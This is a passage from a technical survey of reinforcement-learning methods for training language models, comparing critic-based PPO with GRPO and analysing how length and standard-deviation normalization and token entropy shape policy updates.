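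The researchers acknowledge that matching the number of responses does not account for the computation and memory the critic requires. They also did not compare the critic's predictions with sampled continuations, so BPCO's success does not show that the critic avoids value flattening.

#### Balancing noisy prompts

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, trace instability to differences in how much rewards vary between prompts. For a given state, the expected squared size of the critic's gradient is proportional to

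(V̂(s) − V(s))² + Var(R | s)

Only the first part shrinks as the critic improves. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 on one prompt and 0.05 on another. With an accurate critic, the first prompt's squared gradients are 36 times as large as the second's, although the critic has little left to learn from either. EasyPPO therefore divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. It also splits each batch into four critic updates, so that an outlier distorts only one of them.

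EasyPPO's other change is to train the critic, but not the policy, on responses that reach the length limit before they finish. Many systems leave these responses out of training because their rewards are unreliable. If the critic is also trained without them, it learns the average reward of finished responses only, and training improves that average without discouraging unfinished ones. In one such run, almost every response eventually hit the limit of 32,768 tokens.

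The researchers trained 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models on three tasks: open-ended programming problems with partial scores (FrontierCS), competition mathematics (AIME), and questions that require a search engine (Search-R1). The table gives each method's best validation score out of 100. HL-Gauss is a critic that predicts a probability for each range of rewards. The researchers ran *VAPO* without its imitation loss.

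| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, unfinished responses left out of policy updates | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| PPO with HL-Gauss | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| *VAPO* | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO leads the next-best method by 0.9 to 1.5 points, but the table reports only one run per method and task. The evidence for its stability is stronger. In three FrontierCS runs with different initial critics, EasyPPO never collapsed, while the second method in the table collapsed twice.

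All methods used equally large batches, but the comparison includes no critic-free method, so it cannot show whether a critic improves results enough to justify its extra computation. EasyPPO also samples 16 or 32 responses per prompt to measure how much the rewards vary, so it cannot learn from single responses, which is BPCO's main attraction. EasyPPO uses λ = 1 and corrects for noise between prompts, so its results provide little evidence about credit within a response.

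### When a critic repays its cost

Whether PPO or GRPO performs better may depend on how many responses go into each update. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same policy objective and the same number of responses per update, but PPO sampled one response per prompt and GRPO sampled up to 16.

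The paper describes a gradient estimate by two numbers. Its alignment c is the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient, so 1 means exactly the right direction. Its noise scale ν is the variance of the estimate from one response, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. The expected cosine for a batch is then approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

More responses reduce the effect of ν but cannot raise the cosine above c. A critic can lower ν, but if λ is below 1, its errors can also lower c.

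For example, if GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, and PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 1,000, the expected cosine with 100 responses is 0.16 for GRPO and 0.27 for PPO. With 16,384 responses, it is 0.90 for GRPO and 0.87 for PPO. The cosines are equal at about 11,800 responses. In simulated control tasks, where the researchers could measure the true gradient accurately, the formula closely predicted the cosines they observed.

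The language-model experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics and Qwen3.5-4B on terminal tasks. PPO used a length-dependent λ, as in *VAPO*, with three values of α. A larger α means less reliance on the critic's later predictions. The table gives average test scores in percent.

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
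| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO outperforms GRPO with small batches, but GRPO catches up as the batches get larger. When α is 0.1, PPO falls behind, as the formula predicts for a method whose average gradient points in a slightly wrong direction. GRPO needed more responses to catch up on the terminal tasks than on the math tasks.

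GRPO also needed more episodes per update to overtake PPO when control tasks were longer. In Pendulum, where a motor must swing a pole upright, GRPO overtook PPO with an α of 0.1 at 4 episodes per update when episodes had 5 actions, 256 when they had 25, and 65,536 when they had 200. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, PPO with either of the larger values of α still outperformed GRPO at 65,536 episodes per update when episodes had 200 actions.

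This pattern may help reconcile earlier results. According to Wei and colleagues, *VAPO* and Hou and colleagues reported gains from critics with 512 and 128 responses per update. In the terminal tasks, PPO was clearly ahead at both sizes.

The researchers estimated the GPU time for generating responses, training both models and copying new weights to the machines that generate text. On the terminal tasks, PPO with an α of 0.5 and 128 responses per update scored 33.8% in 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 responses per update and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9%. The estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs on these tasks shared. Adding all of that to this one run would bring PPO to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. With 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matched PPO while using 18–29% less computation.

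The terminal results come from one training run per setting, and each task used only one starting model. All runs had a fixed number of updates, so the results do not show how well each method would eventually perform with longer training.

### Reducing noise or telling tokens apart

The two uses of a critic correspond to two reductions in variance. A baseline of V(x) removes the differences between prompts and leaves Var(R | x), the variation among responses to one prompt. Zhou and colleagues split the remainder using the law of total variance:

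Var(R | x) = E[Var(R | s_t)] + Var(V(s_t))

The last term is the variance in value across the states that responses to the prompt reach at position t. A critic can remove this variance only if it distinguishes between those states. In the three-token example, Var(R | x) is 0.25. Before the answer, the value is either 0.8 or 0.2, which gives a variance of 0.09, so an exact critic leaves a variance of 0.16.

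The control experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that most of a critic's benefit comes from its use as a baseline. PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of PPO with an α of 1.5 at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline in these runs could change at every action, so the result does not show whether the critic helped by accounting for differences between prompts or differences between states.

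Their mathematics experiments come closer to doing so. They compared a critic given the reference answer and a solution with one given only the policy's context. The two were almost equally accurate at the start of a response, but at the last token the informed critic explained 97% of the variance in reward and the other only 53%. Yet the resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems and 0.3 points on the benchmark average. However, these runs used an α of 1.5, which limits the influence of the critic's later predictions on the credit of earlier tokens.

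Some results favour distinguishing between tokens. Hou and colleagues got better results with token-level advantages than with one advantage per turn. Yuan and colleagues got better results with a policy λ slightly below 1, which helps only if changes in the critic's predictions carry useful information. Kazemnejad and colleagues showed that accurate values for each step can speed up learning, though they estimated those values by sampling rather than with a trained value model.

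There is therefore strong evidence that a critic can replace a group baseline, especially when responses take a lot of compute to generate and batches are small, but much weaker evidence that trained critics identify which tokens mattered. When researchers compared critics' predictions with the results of sampled continuations, ordinary PPO critics did poorly, and most of the recent successes do not depend on those predictions being accurate.

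### How widely training runs use critics

Most published work still does not use critics. Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers largely abandoned them after DeepSeek-R1 achieved strong reasoning with GRPO, citing memory use, complexity and unreliable predictions. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature and also found that critic-free policy gradients dominate current practice.

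Some large models, such as GLM-5.2, are still trained with critics. Zhou and colleagues also list SWE-2, which the coding company Cognition introduced in September 2026, among recent work on training with critics, and describe its method as reweighting the policy's baselines by length. We can't tell from these two cases how common critics are among companies that don't publish their training methods.

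## How length and standard-deviation normalization bias credit

Two divisions in the original GRPO objective change the expected gradient. Dividing by response length changes how much each response counts, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes how much each prompt counts.

### Three ways to add up token losses

The program computes a loss ℓ_(i,t) for each token and must combine these losses into one number before it can update the model. Original GRPO averages within each response and then across responses:

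(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t ℓ_(i,t)

*DAPO* averages over all the tokens in the group at once:

(1/Σ_j |y_j|) Σ_i Σ_t ℓ_(i,t)

Dr. GRPO, the variant that Liu and colleagues proposed, divides by a constant L, such as the maximum response length:

(1/(G L)) Σ_i Σ_t ℓ_(i,t)

In the earlier group of four, only the first response is correct. Suppose the responses have 100, 100, 200 and 400 tokens. The table compares the three rules with L = 1,000, using GRPO's advantages for all of them. Each entry is a token's advantage times its weight in the loss, multiplied by 1,000 for readability.

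| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Mean per response | Mean over all tokens | Division by a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1, correct | 100 | 1.73 | 4.33 | 2.17 | 0.43 |
| y_2, wrong | 100 | −0.58 | −1.44 | −0.72 | −0.14 |
| y_3, wrong | 200 | −0.58 | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.14 |
| y_4, wrong | 400 | −0.58 | −0.36 | −0.72 | −0.14 |

Under the per-response mean, each token in the 100-token wrong answer gets four times the penalty of a token in the 400-token one, while the other two rules penalize the tokens equally.

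The policy gradient sums a response's token gradients without dividing by the number of tokens. Dividing by a constant only rescales this sum, which the learning rate can offset. DAPO's mean over all tokens is close to dividing by a constant, but the total token count includes the response's own length. If y_4 had 1,200 tokens instead of 400, the group's total would double to 1,600 and the penalty on each of y_4's tokens would halve. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a manual page for its training library TRL, states that DAPO's rule reduces the length bias but doesn't eliminate it.

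How much length bias remains depends on which tokens the total includes. DAPO's published formula divides by the number of tokens in one group, so if responses to one prompt average 500 tokens and responses to another average 5,000, a token in the second group counts a tenth as much as one in the first. TRL divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, so tokens for both prompts count equally. In a batch of thousands of responses, no single response changes the total much.

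### Short correct answers and long wrong ones

To see what the per-response mean encourages, leave out the standard deviation and use V(x) as the baseline. The expected gradient for one prompt is then

E[ ((R − V(x))/|y|) ∇log π(y | x) ]

This has the form of the REINFORCE gradient, with (R − V(x))/|y| in place of the reward and V(x) held fixed. On a prompt that the model solves a quarter of the time, this modified reward is:

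- +0.0075 for a correct answer of 100 tokens
- +0.0019 for a correct answer of 400 tokens
- −0.0006 for a wrong answer of 400 tokens
- −0.0025 for a wrong answer of 100 tokens

Correct answers therefore score better when they are short, and wrong answers when they are long. The preference for long wrong answers comes from the baseline. Without it, the modified reward would be R/|y|, which is zero for a wrong answer of any length. The proof that a baseline does not bias the gradient fails here because V(x)/|y| depends on tokens the model has not yet generated.

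These two pressures can cancel. Suppose the model in effect chooses a response's length at the start, and responses of n tokens succeed with probability p_n. The average modified reward at that length is (p_n − V(x))/n. If responses of every length are equally accurate, p_n equals V(x) and this average is zero at every length, so training doesn't favor any length over another.

Dividing by response length introduces a bias when accuracy varies with length. Suppose the model solves a prompt 50% of the time overall, but 40% of the time with 200 tokens and 10% with 4,000. The modified rewards then average (0.4 − 0.5)/200 = −0.0005 for the 200-token responses and (0.1 − 0.5)/4,000 = −0.0001 for the 4,000-token ones. The update favours the longer responses, although they succeed far less often.

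The same bias can arise partway through a response. Once the model has made an error it cannot recover from, the reward will be 0 whatever it writes next, so the true gradient does not push it toward a longer or shorter continuation. Under the per-response mean, however, each extra token reduces the penalty per token. Once success is certain, stopping early increases the credit per token. The bias should therefore be strongest when the text so far is enough to predict whether the answer will be right.

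### What happened when researchers removed the normalization

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from MATH with a reward of 1 or 0, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, responses grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematics pretraining showed a similar contrast. The researchers warn that people may mistake GRPO's continued growth in length for a developing ability to reason.

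Dr. GRPO drops division by both response length and standard deviation, so comparing it with GRPO does not isolate the effect of length normalization, although removing that normalization should produce shorter wrong answers. The paper's strongest model, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO, solved 43.3% of the 2024 AIME problems. The paper reports no matching GRPO run for that model, so the score does not show that removing the divisions improves accuracy.

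The evidence from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-known example of growing responses, is less clear. DeepSeek trained this model from DeepSeek-V3-Base with GRPO. Liu and colleagues tested both models on 500 MATH questions. Correct responses averaged 621 characters before training and 4,965 after, while wrong responses averaged 1,039 before and 8,206 after. Both kinds grew about eightfold, so wrong responses remained about 1.7 times as long as correct ones. The researchers suspect that wrong responses are longer because they come more often from hard questions, which require more reasoning. These averages therefore do not show that GRPO lengthened wrong answers in particular.

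Liu and colleagues also inspected five open-source implementations of PPO: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divided each response's loss by its length, although PPO's objective does not include this division. Length normalization could therefore also have contributed to the increases in response length that other groups reported with PPO. The practice predates GRPO's publication. Liu and colleagues suggest that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every training sequence fills the same fixed context, so averaging over tokens means dividing by a constant.

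### How large the effect is

*DAPO* mainly argues that, under the per-response mean, the model learns too little from long correct solutions and is penalized too little for the gibberish and repetition common in overlong ones. Switching to the mean over all tokens raised its AIME score only from 41% to 42%, but *DAPO* reports that the Switch also made training more stable and the growth in length healthier. In *VAPO*, removing the same rule lowered the score by seven points. Both figures depend on the other changes in each system, so neither is a general estimate of the effect.

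#### Groups with very uneven lengths

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared the per-response mean with the mean over all tokens. Training was stable under both for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already writes long chains of reasoning. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the per-response mean made training unstable, and wrong responses became much longer than correct ones. DRPO, another method that averages over each response's tokens, had the same problem.

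The researchers attribute the difference to how much lengths vary among responses to the same prompt. Early in training, the standard deviation of these lengths was 1.10 times the mean for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but only 0.45 times the mean for the other model. The more the lengths differ, the more the weights 1/|y_i| differ. This fits the mathematics, since the per-response mean is harmless when all responses have the same length. However, the evidence comes from only two models, which differ in many other ways.

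A failed replication of GFPO, a method meant to shorten responses, supports the same conclusion. Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt and trained on the eight shortest, but with both models, responses eventually became longer than in the ordinary run. They suspect that discarding long responses also discards the penalty on long wrong ones. The per-response mean weakens the same penalty without removing it.

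#### A stronger effect in GSPO

GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses one importance ratio for the whole response. The gradient of this ratio also contains a factor of 1/|y_i|, so length normalization remains. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that length bias is "not very significant" in GRPO, because correct and wrong responses contribute about equally to each update. In GSPO, they argue, clipping removes more wrong responses than correct ones, so the remaining updates come mostly from correct responses, and length normalization favours shorter correct responses.

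Their evidence comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text. Its responses became steadily shorter with GSPO, but not with GRPO. The researchers' method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss in GSPO by its length, which cancels the factor of 1/|y_i|. With LUSPO, the length stayed stable. Two text models also wrote longer responses and scored higher:

| Model | Method | Average tokens | AIME 2024, % | AIME 2025, % |
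|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6 | 76.3 |

This is good evidence that length normalization matters in GSPO, since the two methods differ only in that factor. The claim about GRPO has weaker support because the experiments include no GRPO run without length normalization. They show only that GRPO's responses did not collapse.

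Subtracting the baseline makes the advantages in a group add up to zero, so the positive and negative advantages balance at any accuracy until clipping or filtering removes some from one side. This undermines another argument by Liu, Yin and colleagues, who expect high accuracy to shorten responses and low accuracy to lengthen them because one kind of response, correct or incorrect, then outnumbers the other.

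#### Training on only correct or only wrong responses

In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) deliberately removed this balance by computing GRPO's advantages for the full group, then updating the model on only the correct responses or only the wrong ones. With length normalization, updating on only correct responses should favour short responses, while updating on only wrong ones should favour long responses.

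The researchers did not report response lengths for these runs, but they tested the models with a limit of 8,192 tokens as well as the usual 32,768. A larger drop in accuracy under the tighter limit probably means that a model relies more on long responses. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, in percent.

| Trained on | Length normalization | AIME 2024 | Same, 8,192 tokens | AMC 2023 | Same, 8,192 tokens |
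|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses | yes | 35.0 | 29.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| Correct responses | yes | 34.0 | 30.3 | 69.5 | 67.1 |
| Wrong responses | no | 33.2 | 28.3 | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| Correct responses | no | 33.7 | 30.0 | 68.7 | 66.2 |

With length normalization, the limit lowered scores on AMC, a set of competition problems, by 4.8 points for the model trained on wrong responses and 2.4 points for the model trained on correct responses. Without normalization, the drops were 4.2 and 2.6 points. The gap between the two models narrowed slightly on both tests, as the theory predicts, but something else accounted for most of it, even where nothing cancelled the bias. This model is also the one that Nohara and colleagues found stable under the per-response mean, so the effect might be larger in a model whose responses vary more in length.

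### Other reasons why responses change length

Responses can grow longer without bias, because the true gradient favors length when longer reasoning solves more problems, as the early part of the Dr. GRPO run illustrates. Training data can also outweigh the bias. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added DAPO's mathematics problems, which need more complex reasoning, to the training data of their image-and-text model, GSPO's responses grew longer instead of collapsing. LUSPO's responses were still longer, and it averaged 45.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.6% for GSPO.

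Removing length normalization does not guarantee a good response length either. Nohara and colleagues trained otherwise similar models with different length penalties, so their responses differed in length. In many of their comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7% of the 2024 AIME problems with about 6,600 tokens per response. Without a penalty, it used more than 12,000 tokens and solved 19.5%, although this run used the mean over all tokens. On the harder 2025 AIME, the same model kept improving with length, from 13.3% to 21.5%.

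Unexpectedly, as responses grew longer, a model's most common answer was correct on more problems, even though its individual responses differed from that answer more often. A single response can therefore become less reliable while the majority answer improves.

Truncation is another possible cause. A response that reaches the length limit before it states an answer usually counts as wrong, even if its reasoning is sound. The reward therefore discourages long responses, however the losses are added up. In *DAPO*, leaving truncated responses out of the loss raised the AIME score from 30% to 36%. Later, adding a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily up to the 20,480-token limit raised the score from 38% to 41%.

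Truncation during testing can also make long responses look worse than they are. To check, Nohara and colleagues doubled the testing limit to 64,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Accuracy still declined at the longest lengths, so truncation does not explain the decline.

The clearest test for length bias is to compare two runs that differ only in how they add up token losses, and to measure the lengths of correct and wrong responses to the same prompts separately. Averages over all prompts are misleading because hard prompts tend to produce both longer responses and more errors.

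### What training libraries do by default

By mid-2026, popular libraries had largely abandoned the per-response mean. TRL's GRPO trainer averages over all tokens in the batch by default, and Hugging Face advises against the per-response mean because of its length bias. In the source code of verl, the library used for the *DAPO* experiments, the standard policy loss has the same default. AReaL, another open-source training system, also omits length normalization in its default GRPO settings, according to its *grpo series* documentation.

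GSPO is an exception. For GSPO, verl's code always uses the per-response mean, as does the recipe for reproducing it in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. Switching from GRPO to GSPO with these settings therefore brings back length normalization, whose effect appears strongest in GSPO.

Division by the standard deviation has lasted longer than length normalization. TRL and verl still divide by each group's standard deviation by default, while AReaL normalizes over the whole batch. Using Dr. GRPO in either TRL or verl requires changing two settings, one for the loss and one for the standard deviation. verl's guide, *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, also tells users to turn off the KL term in the loss. When a paper reports using "GRPO" with one of these libraries, its training may therefore have included division by the standard deviation but not length normalization.

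### How the standard deviation reweights prompts

Let p be the probability that the model solves a prompt, with a reward of 1 or 0. In a large group, the mean reward is close to p and the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). The average of (R − p) ∇log π(y | x) is ∇p, the gradient of the success rate. After the division, the expected update for this prompt is

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so this update is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Davis and Recht (2025) conclude in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, whereas an algorithm that only subtracts a baseline raises the average of p. They derive similar objectives for other methods. The last three columns show how much each objective rises per unit increase in p.

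| Method | Objective for each prompt | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a baseline only | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dividing by the standard deviation | 2 arcsin √p | 4.59 | 2 | 4.59 |
| Dividing by the variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 21.1 | 4 | 21.1 |
| Averaging over correct responses only | log p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |

With GRPO, an extra percentage point of accuracy on a prompt with p = 0.05 counts 2.3 times as much as on a prompt with p = 0.5. If the two prompts compete, training will trade up to 2.3 points on the second for one point on the first, even when this lowers average accuracy. A prompt with p = 0.95 gets the same extra weight as one with p = 0.05, so GRPO favours very easy prompts as well as very hard ones.

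Very hard and very easy prompts usually have a small ∇p, so the extra weight need not make them dominate the update. Suppose a single model parameter sets the log-odds of success. Then ∇p = p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.05. Without division by the standard deviation, the gradient from the prompt with p = 0.5 is 5.3 times as large as the gradient from the other. With it, the gradients are 0.5 and 0.22, a ratio of 2.3. Dividing by the variance instead would make them equal.

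#### Small groups weaken the effect

The arcsine result holds for large groups. Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for groups of any size. Suppose that s of the other G − 1 responses are correct. The advantage of y_i is then some number b_s if it is correct and a_s if it is wrong. Averaged over y_i, the update is

b_s ∇p + a_s ∇(1 − p) = (b_s − a_s) ∇p

The prompt's weight is the average of b_s − a_s over the possible values of s. In a group of four with s = 0, a correct y_i has an advantage of 1.73. A wrong y_i makes all the rewards equal, so its advantage is 0, and the difference is 1.73. For s = 1, 2 and 3, the differences are 1.58, 1.58 and 1.73. Applying the formula to several group sizes gives these weights:

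| Group size | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 1.93 | 3.27 | 1.69 |
| 64 | 1.98 | 4.34 | 2.19 |
| Very large | 2.00 | 4.59 | 2.29 |

In groups of four, the division barely changes the balance between these two prompts. At p = 0.05, 81% of such groups contain no correct response and contribute nothing, and a lone correct response has an advantage of at most √3. With 64 responses per prompt, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the division has almost its full effect. A larger constant in the denominator also weakens the reweighting and moves the objective closer to p.

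### Whether very hard and very easy prompts deserve more weight

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to p. With only one prompt, they all have the same best solution, because each rises whenever p rises. The same is true with many prompts if the model can learn to solve all of them every time. Davis and Recht compare the choice to one between two standard classification losses, neither of which is always better. On this view, standard-deviation normalization matters only when prompts compete or when training stops before the model has mastered them, but most training runs on hard problems meet at least one of these conditions.

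One argument for the division is that it evens out how much noise each prompt adds to the batch. Without it, the average squared advantage in a group is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a prompt the model solves half the time and 0.0475 for one it solves 5% of the time. The first prompt therefore adds much more noise, as well as more signal. After the division, the average squared advantage is 1 in every group with mixed results. Lambert's argument that rare correct responses may be especially valuable also supports the division, but only for hard prompts, and the division gives the same extra weight to a prompt the model already solves 95% of the time.

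Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify errors in the checker. If the checker wrongly rejects one of 16 correct responses, GRPO gives that response an advantage of −3.87, compared with −0.94 without the division. If it wrongly accepts one of 16 incorrect responses, the advantage is +3.87, and GRPO amplifies the reward for a rare exploit in the same way. These errors matter most on prompts that GRPO gives extra weight, because a single mistaken reward there differs from all the others.

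The division is also useful because, as Hugging Face notes, the size of an unscaled update depends directly on the scale of the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch removes this dependence and, within a batch, keeps the relative weights that prompts have when the objective is p. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, *Tricks or Traps?* found that this scaling, combined with the mean over all tokens, consistently outperformed GRPO and DAPO. That result favours the batch-level standard deviation, but GRPO and DAPO also differ from this combination in other ways.

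Dividing the advantage by a batch-level standard deviation, or not dividing it at all, fits the goal of maximizing average accuracy on the training prompts more closely than dividing by each group's standard deviation. Per-group division makes sense if progress on very hard and very easy prompts is worth more than its effect on that average. Experiments have not settled whether it is, because the main comparisons changed the standard-deviation normalization and the rule for adding up token losses at the same time.

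## Why tokens with equal advantages receive unequal updates

RLOO and GRPO give every token of a response the same advantage, yet the probabilities of those tokens change by very different amounts. The advantage only multiplies ∇log π(y_t | s_t), which is much larger for some tokens than for others. Importance ratios, clipping and the KL penalty also alter the update, often separately for each token.

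### Near-certain tokens barely move

A language model's last layer gives every token k in the vocabulary a score z_k, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

π(k | s_t) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For the sampled token a, the log-probability is

log π(a | s_t) = z_a − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The first term has a derivative of 1 with respect to z_a. The sum has a derivative of π(k | s_t) with respect to any logit z_k. An update with advantage A therefore pushes the logits in proportion to

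- A(1 − π(a | s_t)) for the sampled token
- −A π(k | s_t) for every other token k

The gradient with respect to a sampled token's logit is 0.01A if the token had a probability of 0.99, and 0.70A if it had a probability of 0.30. The resulting changes in probability differ even more. If A = 1 and each token has only one alternative, a gradient step of size 0.1 on the logits raises the first token's probability from 0.99000 to 0.99002 and the second's from 0.300 to 0.330.

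A near-certain choice can still change, because the model occasionally samples the alternative. If the alternative has probability 0.01, sampling it gives its logit a gradient of 0.99A, where A is its advantage. Suppose a state has two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, and the first option's value is higher by D. The average gradient on the first option's logit is p(1 − p)D, which is 0.0099D at p = 0.99 and 0.21D at p = 0.30. The model therefore learns about 21 times more slowly at p = 0.99, even with exact advantages for every token. PPO has the same problem because the p(1 − p) factor comes from the policy gradient.

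These formulas describe a change to the logits of one state. But training changes weights that all states share, so an update for one token also changes token probabilities in other states.

### Training on high-entropy tokens only

Entropy measures how undecided the model is in a state:

H(s_t) = −Σ_k π(k | s_t) log π(k | s_t)

The entropy of the next-token distribution is 0 nats if one token is certain and 0.69 nats for an even choice between two. As the sampled token's probability approaches 1, the entropy and the size of the logit gradient shrink to zero. *GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves that the ratio of their logarithms approaches 1 in this limit. Low-entropy tokens therefore tend to have small gradients.

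Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, asked whether training needs those tokens. They first measured the entropy of over a million tokens in Qwen3-8B's responses to AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas.

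The researchers then trained each of three base models twice with DAPO, once on all tokens and once on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Scores are percentages, and the last two columns are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Tokens trained on | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average score | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | all | 33.3 | 25.4 | 53.7 | 4,022 |
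| Qwen3-8B | top 20% | 34.6 | 26.3 | 54.2 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | all | 45.2 | 38.1 | 61.4 | 4,752 |
| Qwen3-14B | top 20% | 50.4 | 42.9 | 64.4 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | all | 55.8 | 45.6 | 66.6 | 5,849 |
| Qwen3-32B | top 20% | 63.5 | 56.7 | 70.7 | 7,227 |

Training the 8B model on only the other 80% of tokens lowered its performance substantially.

The softmax effect explains why dropping confident tokens does little harm. Selecting tokens by entropy also doesn't distort the credit given to the remaining tokens, because a state's entropy is fixed before the model picks a token there. Neither point explains why the larger models improved. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models explored better, since training on the top 20% of tokens kept the policy's overall entropy higher than training on the top 10%, the top 50% or all tokens. Responses also became 24% to 61% longer, which may account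 for part of the gain.

#### Later tests

The finding combines the claim that a fifth of the tokens is enough with the claim that they should be the fifth with the highest entropy. The first claim has held up better.

In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a random fifth of its tokens and reached 42.6% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for all tokens. In a second setup, the average score was 34.4% with either all tokens or the highest-entropy fifth, and 33.7% with a random fifth. But on AIME, the high-entropy version scored only 1.8%, compared with 5.8% for all tokens.

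Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Is Not Enough*, found that selecting tokens by entropy helped more in mathematics than on questions about images. Over three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on the highest-entropy fifth of tokens gave an average of 21.4% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 20.0% for all tokens and 16.4% for a random fifth. On questions about images, the averages were 56.2%, 56.5% and 56.0%, in the same order. The researchers argue that tokens that depend on the image often have low entropy. They added noise to the images and identified the fifth of tokens whose predictions changed most. Selecting by entropy included only 59% of these.

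Lv and colleagues compared training on only the highest-entropy fifth of tokens with training on all tokens. They used 12 settings across mathematics, programming and commonsense questions, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Training on the highest-entropy fifth did better in six settings. Their own method multiplies each token's entropy by the size of the factor that scales its gradient, so it also accounts for the advantage and for clipping. It did better than training on all tokens in all 12 settings, by 0.3 to 2.1 points.

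They also found that training on low-entropy tokens can improve a model considerably. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the lowest-entropy 80% of tokens raised its average score from 13.0% to 35.8%, while training on all tokens raised it to 41.1%. Some of that early improvement could come from learning the answer format. None of these three comparisons used a model above 8 billion parameters, so they do not test the larger gains that Wang and colleagues reported at 14 and 32 billion.

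High entropy is also an imperfect sign that a choice matters. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that entropy can be high when the options are equivalent wordings, such as "company" and "company's". In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) separated uncertainty about connectives and formatting from uncertainty about content. In models trained on mathematics or on another model's reasoning, connectives and formatting made up 26% to 41% of the highest-entropy fifth of tokens. Some of these tokens still matter, because a connective can steer the reasoning that follows.

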